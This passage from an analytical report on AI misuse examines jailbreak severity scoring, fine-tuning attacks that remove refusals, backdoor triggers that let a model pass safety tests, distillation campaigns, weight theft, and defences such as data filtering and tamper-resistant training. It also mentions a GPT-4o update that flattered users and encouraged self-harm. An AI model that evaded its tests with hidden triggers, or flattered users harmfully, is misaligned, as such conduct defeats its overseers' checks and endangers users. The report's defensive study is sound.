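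Evaluators can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique produced one very dangerous result, if several jailbreaks were worse in combination, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

The last column shows how the Amazon finding might score. These ratings are unofficial and based on a rough reading of the public descriptions.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
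|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output gives even experts abilities beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models find the same flaws |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and tasks | Low to medium. It worked on several flaws, but mainly for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Medium. The request is ordinary, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards |
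| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to stumble on | High. Any programmer might ask a model to repair code |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding scores zero for capability gain, so it is CJS-0 and the other three rows don't count. If it scored even one point for capability gain, the other rows would be added, and the high discoverability score would push the total up. Moussouris's argument that nobody can fix the behaviour could then also justify raising the level. The June dispute is therefore largely about the capability gain score.

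Capability gain is also the hardest criterion for outsiders to score, because they have to decide which tools count as already available, obtain them and repeat the test with them. The developer is usually best placed to do this, but it also benefits most from a low score.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, followed in November with its own proposed jailbreak ratings, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The ratings resemble CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and cover capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the criteria in Anthropic's draft.

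Developers can rate only the jailbreaks they hear about. Most exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 lets anyone report a jailbreak that enables hacking without signing a confidentiality agreement, and tell other affected companies about it. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it excludes jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

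### Does a bypass matter if weaker models can do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If an attacker can get the same result from a model that needs no jailbreak, the jailbreak adds no risk. The principle is sound, and without it a developer would have to treat every jailbreak as an emergency, however trivial its output. Whether it settles the Amazon case depends on what counts as the same result.

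Anthropic's published comparison covers the software flaws described in Amazon's report. The researchers had used known flaws and ones they planted, which may well have been easy to find. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a weaker model can find eight of them while Fable 5 can find all ten. If a test includes only some of those eight, the two models will look equally good, even though an attacker could find two more flaws with Fable 5. A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that weaker models miss.

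The difference could be large. On ExploitBench, the model underlying Fable 5 got almost twice as far towards a working exploit as Opus 4.8. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model loses little of its ability when jailbroken, particularly if the jailbreak adds little text. Amazon's researchers had only reworded an ordinary request, so if their technique had worked on harder tasks, the answers would probably have been close to Fable 5's best.

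The safeguards might still have stopped those harder tasks, since a long, sophisticated exploit looks less like routine maintenance than a simple repair. However, they allowed one exploit demonstration, so the technique was not limited to repairs.

The officials and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. The official who told Axios that only Mythos posed a threat was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was comparing the answers Amazon had obtained. Mythos can be far more dangerous than GPT-5.5 even if this jailbreak produced nothing that GPT-5.5 couldn't. To link that danger to the jailbreak, the government needed evidence that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's special abilities, and its public statements contained none.

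It also matters which weaker models an attacker can use. Someone who switches to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 still has to evade a provider. Kimi K2.7 supports Anthropic's argument better because its weights are open, so an attacker can run it without a provider.

More recent tests suggest that attackers often have such an alternative. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) sent 1,849 hacking-related misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These figures measure how often the models complied, not how well they could carry out an attack. An open model is an alternative only if it is also skilled enough for the task.

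Anthropic had a strong interest in winning the argument. Its best models were offline, and it had filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the irony that, after months of warning about Mythos's hacking skills, the company now had to stress how much other models could do. The two positions are compatible, since the warnings were about the model without its safeguards. But the same company built the model, ran the comparison and helped write the scale on which the result counts as zero. Publishing the flaws and the test results would let outsiders repeat the comparison, and should carry little risk because Amazon's researchers used known or planted flaws.

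## Fine-tuning, copying and theft of closed models

People can get around a closed model's safeguards without a jailbreak prompt. A customer with permission to fine-tune the model can upload training examples and get back a version that refuses fewer requests. A competitor can collect the model's answers and train a different model on them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider.

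### Fine-tuning through an API

To fine-tune a hosted model, a customer uploads a file of example requests and answers. The provider trains a copy of the model on the file and gives the customer an address for sending requests to the new version, but the weights never leave the provider's computers.

The training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes the example answers more likely. In symbols, it minimises

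−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a request in the file, sᵢ the standing instructions that go with it, aᵢ the answer the customer wants, and p the probability that the model gives that answer. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so training can weaken its refusals, whether or not the customer intends this.

Soon after OpenAI began offering this service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how much it could weaken the model's safeguards. The team wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The original model gave six answers that scored 5, or 1.8%. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, it gave 293, or 88.8%. As far as the team could tell,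 OpenAI's screening of training files did not flag the examples.

Better screening could have caught those examples, since GPT-4 recognised a larger set of 100 as harmful. The team therefore wrote ten more examples with no harmful content, to teach the model to put obedience first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged them, and fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful responses from zero to 87.3%.

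The team also tested a possible repair, which was to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data.

| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with refusals mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |

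The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Mixing refusals into the training data helped every time but never restored the original level of safety. A provider can require every customer to include refusals because the provider runs the training.

These results are dated, since they concern a 2023 model and the defences of that year, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about them before publishing. The tests measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers would have been very useful to a criminal. But they showed that a customer could remove a closed model's refusals without seeing its weights.

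Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for customers of its Foundry service, requires at least ten examples but warns that so few will not noticeably influence the model's answers. That advice is sensible for a company teaching a model its house style, but ten examples were enough to remove refusals. Removing refusals is easier because the model can already answer the requests, and Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training changes models only superficially.

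### Safeguards that wear away by accident

The last row of the table involves no attacker. Alpaca is a public collection of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. One pass of fine-tuning on it raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% (from 18 to 105 out of 330). With Dolly, a similar collection, the share rose from 4.5% to 23.9%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less thoroughly.

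A hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft medical notes could therefore end up with one that also writes malware. The hospital might never find out, since its staff have no reason to ask for it. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards survive such changes, criticises the common practice of evaluating only the original model. A developer's published safety scores describe the model before the hospital changed it, so somebody has to test the fine-tuned version.

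### What providers check and still offer

Microsoft checks for harmful content both before and after a customer's model is fine-tuned, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o. Software first scans the customer's training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, another system holds simulated conversations with the new model, and the customer can't deploy the model if it produces harmful content too often. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a model that fails.

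OpenAI also screens training files and tests the finished model. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda, sexual content and illicit advice, each with its own pass mark. OpenAI keeps a model blocked if it fails too many tests in any category, and tells the customer which categories it failed. Neither company's list has a separate category for biological weapons or hacking, though OpenAI and Anthropic built special classifiers for these subjects on their newest models. "Illicit" advice presumably includes some of both, but a broad test can miss a model that has become dangerous in one specialised area.

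Google also lets customers fine-tune its closed models, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. An earlier Google Cloud guide gives a limit of ten million text examples for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That guide explains how to check a tuned model's performance but doesn't mention screening for harmful data, though Google may still do it.

More recent research gives reasons to doubt that these checks are enough. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains that the usual defences examine one item at a time, whether a training example, a test answer or a live request. An attacker can choose examples that each look harmless but together change the model's behaviour. The altered model can also pass its tests if it misbehaves only when a request contains a trigger that the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues built such a model in 2023. It gave harmful answers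 to 4.2% of the test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. *TamperBench*'s attacks include hidden triggers and poisoned training data, so developers can now test for these weaknesses routinely.

A trigger hides the harmful behavior from a test before deployment. But when the attacker uses the trigger, the harmful answer passes through the provider's computers, where a classifier can block it. Monitoring live requests is therefore a better safeguard against this attack than testing the model once.

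Stricter screening also produces false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that the company rejected, without explanation, training files they considered clean. One objected to spending time and money on a dataset only for OpenAI to block the same data a month later. The customers are describing their own data, but their complaint is plausible because a filter that looks for suspicious patterns as well as harmful words will catch more innocent files.

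OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its retirement schedule, organisations that had never used the service could no longer start using it from 7 May 2026, and inactive customers could no longer create new jobs from 2 July. The remaining customers can do so until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in the schedule, so the closure can't be taken as an admission that the safeguards failed. By June the guide listed only models from the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025.

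Customers can still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft. In May 2026 Microsoft announced "gated" general availability for GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of grading answers instead of examples to imitate. But hosted fine-tuning is mostly available on models well behind the best, which limits what an attacker can gain, because removing an old model's refusals does not give it a new model's abilities.

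### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can use the same kind of training, but with example answers written by a stronger model. The technique is standard and often legitimate. OpenAI's guide explains how to collect good answers from GPT-4.1 and train the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on them, so that it does a particular task about as well for less money. The dispute is over companies that collect a rival's answers without permission and use them to train their own models.

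A copy of the library's chatbot can inherit its abilities without its safeguards. If a competitor records 100,000 of the chatbot's answers about finding and choosing books and trains a new chatbot on them, the new one learns to recommend books. It doesn't learn to keep the endings of detective novels secret, because the competitor never asked about endings and so recorded no refusals. Even if the data included some refusals, the competitor could delete them. The answers also don't contain the library's filters or its records of suspicious readers, so the copy lacks those too.

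Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit copies of its Claude models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. The argument is sound but has two limits. First, a copy can't learn directly from answers that the original refused to give, so distilling a well-guarded model shouldn't yield its instructions for making a weapon. General skills do carry over, however, including the ability to write and repair software, which is most of what a hacker needs. Second, the company making the copy can add its own safeguards. Moonshot AI, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, removed hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

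In February 2026, Anthropic published its first figures. It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so a provider has little chance of spotting such a campaign by checking accounts one at a time. It has to detect similar questions or other shared traits across thousands of accounts.

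Collecting the answers costs little for a company that trains large models. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, they would cost $160,000. Longer answers and higher prices could multiply that by ten or more, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. The answers don't replace all of that development work, because the copier still needs a capable model to train on them.

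In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September threat report described nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba, an average of more than 1.6 million a day. These figures don't give a reliable growth rate, because the June and September counts may overlap and part of the increase since February could come from better detection.

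The US government made similar accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies named in February, and says they have copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they consider these campaigns the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about them.

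### Countermeasures and replies

People who copy a model especially want its chain of thought, because a worked solution is more useful for training than a final answer. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's, but Сизов reports that some of the campaigns got Claude to reveal its reasoning. Fable 5's safeguards now block such attempts.

Hiding the reasoning means honest users can't check how the model reached its answer. It also can't fully prevent distillation, because copiers can still learn from any useful answers the model gives.

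Providers also ban accounts and refuse service in some countries. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies get around this by spreading their requests over several cloud services and resellers, some of which automatically hide who the user is. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and use a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. No single provider or reseller sees the whole campaign, so they have good reason to exchange information about suspicious accounts.

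Much of the public reply has come from people outside the accused companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used way of compressing models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

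Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too, but that doesn't answer the accusation that these companies used false accounts to do it. Judging this requires evidence about who controlled the accounts. Anthropic is best placed to collect that evidence and chooses how much to publish, but it competes with the companies it accuses. The advisory gives the accusation more weight, though the government that issued it openly wants to keep America's lead over China.

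Even if every attribution is correct, the numbers do not show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has traced campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but says the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Sixteen million exchanges could be the basis of a new model or a minor addition to a much larger dataset.

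DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their models. If much of these models' ability comes from distillation, some of the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI offer only through an API become available to download a few months later, without the two companies' consent or safeguards. Keeping weights private would then only delay the spread of those abilities.

### Stolen and leaked weights

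Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model, not the approximation that distillation produces. This includes abilities that the provider's classifiers normally keep from users. The thief needs software to run the model and enough chips, which is an obstacle for an individual but not for a government or a large company. The weights still contain the model's trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, without a provider inspecting the training file.

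Someone who steals a closed model may keep the copy secret, so fewer people can misuse it than if the developer had released it openly. But defenders and independent researchers can't study it, and the developer may not know about the theft. A developer that relies on monitoring its own traffic could miss an attack that uses the stolen copy.

The known thefts and leaks mostly involve models less dangerous than today's. In October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The weights of its image model were soon circulating online. In January 2024 an unfamiliar language model appeared on Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Meta's LLaMA and Stability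 AI's Stable Diffusion also leaked after their developers had begun giving copies to outsiders. Of these four models, only NovelAI's was taken in a break-in, while the others leaked through someone the developer had trusted with the weights.

These cases are weak evidence of how often theft happens, because people learned of them when the files appeared in public. A spy who stole a leading model would have good reason to keep the files secret.

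Developers can make theft harder by limiting how many employees can reach the weights and how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. In compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 1.4 terabytes. Copying a closed model of that size would take about 19 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but 13 days at ten megabits per second, which gives a security team time to notice. Such a limit need not inconvenience customers, because the text they receive is tiny compared with the weights.

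Anthropic announced measures of this kind in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 standard for Claude Opus 4. They included limits on outgoing data and a rule that no single employee could authorise access to the weights. Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

Much of this remains voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models, and note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. One is the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them against theft. A company can restrict who uses its chatbot and still fail to secure the model's weights, so a promise of closed release is incomplete without a commitment to security.

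### What each permission gives away

Each permission a provider adds moves a hosted model closer to open release. A customer who can fine-tune a model has one of the main powers of someone who has downloaded it. Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the downloadable Llama 2. Gomes (2026) cites this result in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to argue that restricting open weights addresses only part of the problem and does not fix the deeper weakness.

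That is true of the refusals built into a model, but the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo was still on OpenAI's computers. The company could inspect its answers or delete it, which Meta could not do with an altered copy of Llama 2.

| What an outsider has | What the provider can still monitor | What the provider can still revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Requests and answers | Further access |
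| Answers with the full reasoning | Requests and answers | Further access |
| A fine-tuned hosted model | The training file, the new model and its use | The new model and the account |
| A distilled copy | Only the questions used to make it | Nothing once the copier has enough answers |
| Stolen weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The table shows that fine-tuning is less open than it seems. The customer can change a great deal, but the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Plain access to answers seems much more closed, but the provider can't take back answers it has sent, and millions of them can be used to train a competitor's model. A provider worried about copying therefore has to watch the volume and pattern of use, even when each request is harmless.

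Gomes makes a better point about regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's refusals may be the most dangerous change anyone can make, but it takes so little computation that it falls below any threshold for significance. The provider of a hosted model can fill this gap with its own checks.

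Under its retirement schedule, OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they are based on, so customers lose all access to them. GPT-4.1 closes on 14 January 2027, and a customer who fine-tunes it on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the result for little more than a week. A model that someone trained on GPT-4.1's answers and runs on their own computers will keep working after that date.

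## What changes when anyone can download the weights

A hospital that downloads a model gets the same weights that run on the developer's servers, but not the developer's classifiers, records of past requests or security staff.

### Which safeguards survive the download

Classifiers are the easiest safeguards to lose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) encourages developers to publish filters alongside their weights, but notes that anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Even commercial hosts differ in whether they use a filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on Moonshot AI's own service, which had a filter, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one.

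A downloaded model still refuses some requests, but removing its refusals is cheap. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed refusals from an open-weight DeepSeek model and from the closed models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

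Only one person has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because others can download the altered version. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 hold original uncensored models and 8,164 hold compressed copies. The rest hold blends of several models or training data for removing refusals. On GitHub, 1,643 applications use or recommend an uncensored model.

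These are counts of repositories, so one popular model can appear many times, and they don't show how many users mean harm. Some people want an uncensored model for writing violent fiction, and Franco used one to test Claude's safeguards. But some harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

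A patch for an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A flaw in a popular open-weight model can also spread to every product that other companies build on it.

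The developer can't monitor use or ban accounts on a privately run copy, so it can't see attacks or learn from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made. It also points out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and alter, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Those barriers are lower once somebody has published a compressed, uncensored copy.

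### The DeepSeek and Kimi tests

In 2026, FAR.AI tested whether two leading open-weight models would refuse harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that required no expertise in machine learning each succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain.

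The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time. The quickest was a jailbreak that somebody had already shared on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that strong models lose little when jailbroken.

In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported a similar result. Kimi complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the testers started its answer with the same short text each time.

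FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, so it was testing a hosted copy. DeepSeek could have protected that copy with classifiers and blocked a jailbreak that was already public. The test is therefore evidence of weak safeguards and doesn't show that these models failed because their weights are open. Closed models can have weak safeguards too, as FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 showed.

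FAR.AI doesn't specify with its headline figures for Kimi whether it tested the model on Moonshot AI's own service or on a downloaded copy. This matters because Moonshot can stop users of its service from writing the start of an answer, or check the finished answer with a classifier. But whoever runs a downloaded copy controls all the text it processes, so Moonshot can't block the technique there.

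Struppek and colleagues warn that a jailbreak for an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely. This is correct, but follows from how downloads work, not from the test. Neither test examined whether open weights contributed indirectly to the weak safeguards. They may have, since a company has less reason to pay for strong filters if the people it blocks can run the same model elsewhere.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

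A developer that plans to publish weights has to build its safeguards into them. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls data curation the safeguard currently hardest to strip out after release (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

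The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered material related to biological weapons out of the data for some versions. The strictest filter discarded every document that matched a list of terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from the final part, many of them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training took.

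The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A step is one adjustment of the weights. That is a great improvement on refusals, which can disappear after a few dozen steps, but it isn't much of an expense. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token:

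6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about nine hours, which costs less than $30 at $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Processing the same amount of text with a model that used 100 times as many parameters for each token would cost less than $3,000.

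Finding the text may be harder than paying for the chips. 305 million tokens would fill about 2,300 books of 100,000 words each, at three quarters of a word per token. A state weapons programme might have that much specialised text, but a lone amateur probably wouldn't. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. If the library's chatbot had never seen the last chapter of a detective novel, it couldn't reveal the murderer from memory, but it could still explain the ending to a reader who pasted in the chapter. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats if the prompt included a relevant paper or textbook. Somebody who already has the right paper needs less help, but many models can now search the web for such material themselves.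 Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a filtered model searches less effectively than one that knows the subject.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It is easier to recognise a virology paper than to find every sentence that might teach a model to be rude. OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, apparently with little effect. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

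*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a useful document may contain only a few unwanted passages. It found that filtering reduced ability in the forbidden subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. In protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text, fine-tuning restored almost all the ability that filtering had removed, but larger models needed more fine-tuning. Both findings suggest that filtering may work better on larger models. However, Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

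A theoretical result also limits what filtering can guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) considers a model trained with perfect filtering. If D is a random sample of harmful data and θ is the model's weights, their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is zero:

I(D; θ) = 0

If a developer filters every document about a dangerous subject out of the training data, the weights contain nothing taken from those documents. But the model could still learn the subject quickly later, because harmless data can teach related skills. For example, a model trained on a thousand detective novels could quickly pick up the plot of a new one. To show that its model resists fine-tuning, a developer therefore has to fine-tune it and measure the result, even if the filter was perfect.

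### Moonshot AI's cut

Leading developers rarely publish results from training a model both with and without security material, but Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company noticed that the model got better at hacking as training increased, although it hadn't set out to teach hacking. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

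It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at making the program run code of its choosing. Constantin reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
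| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered K3's score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new training had added. That doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. These figures may come from a very small test, since all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If the test had 21 tasks, the model failed two more of them after the removal.

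One explanation is that hacking and programming overlap. A model that can trace how a program handles memory can use that skill to repair a flaw or to exploit one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities. The removal also came too late to erase what K3 had already learned, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3.

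In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US testing body CAISI, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

K3.1 Pro is much closer to Claude Mythos 5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June because of its hacking skills. Six months later, anyone who can afford the hardware can run a model that does about as well on these tests, even though its developer tried to reduce its hacking skills.

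Moonshot AI's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would push the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It didn't promise to make Kimi harmless. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The AISI result is consistent with that claim, because Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. But the best closed models run behind classifiers, so a slightly weaker open model can still be more useful to a criminal.

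### Training that resists tampering

Other defences try to make a finished model hard to alter. Some developers use "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. Others simulate an attack during training. In outline, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harmful(A(θ))

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model performs, and A(θ) is the model's weights after an attacker fine-tunes it. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary work. The second rewards weights that stay bad at harmful work even after the attack, and λ sets how much that matters compared with usefulness.

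Developers can simulate only the attacks they think of, so their models may still be vulnerable to others. They often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attacked such models, the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

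An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that methods that take fewer resources could draw out harmful knowledge that the defences had left in place. Adding one of these methods to the training made models more resistant to it, but the developer still has to add attacks one at a time.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress knowledge during a model's initial training. Their method starts with filtered data and alternates two kinds of training step. A step on ordinary text changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L, which lowers the loss L, where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the step size. A step on text about the unwanted subject changes the weights to θ + η∇L, which raises the loss and makes the model worse at predicting that text.

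The experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a suppressed model with one billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone. In larger models, the suppression also did less damage to other knowledge for the same amount of protection. If the same factor applied to the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would still cost only about $500, but the attacker would need about 46,000 books' worth of text instead of 2,300.

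Combining defences can cover some of the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues made their most tamper-resistant model by adding post-training defences to filtering. One of these, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt supplied the dangerous information, though fine-tuning could remove that protection. No defence yet stops a determined attacker from altering a model and then giving it the dangerous information.

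### Testing the worst case

Because people will alter an open-weight model, testing it only as released understates the risk. A developer can instead fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

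OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It also examines whether the release would noticeably advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, the company trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

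The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High level in both subjects. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the altered model. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

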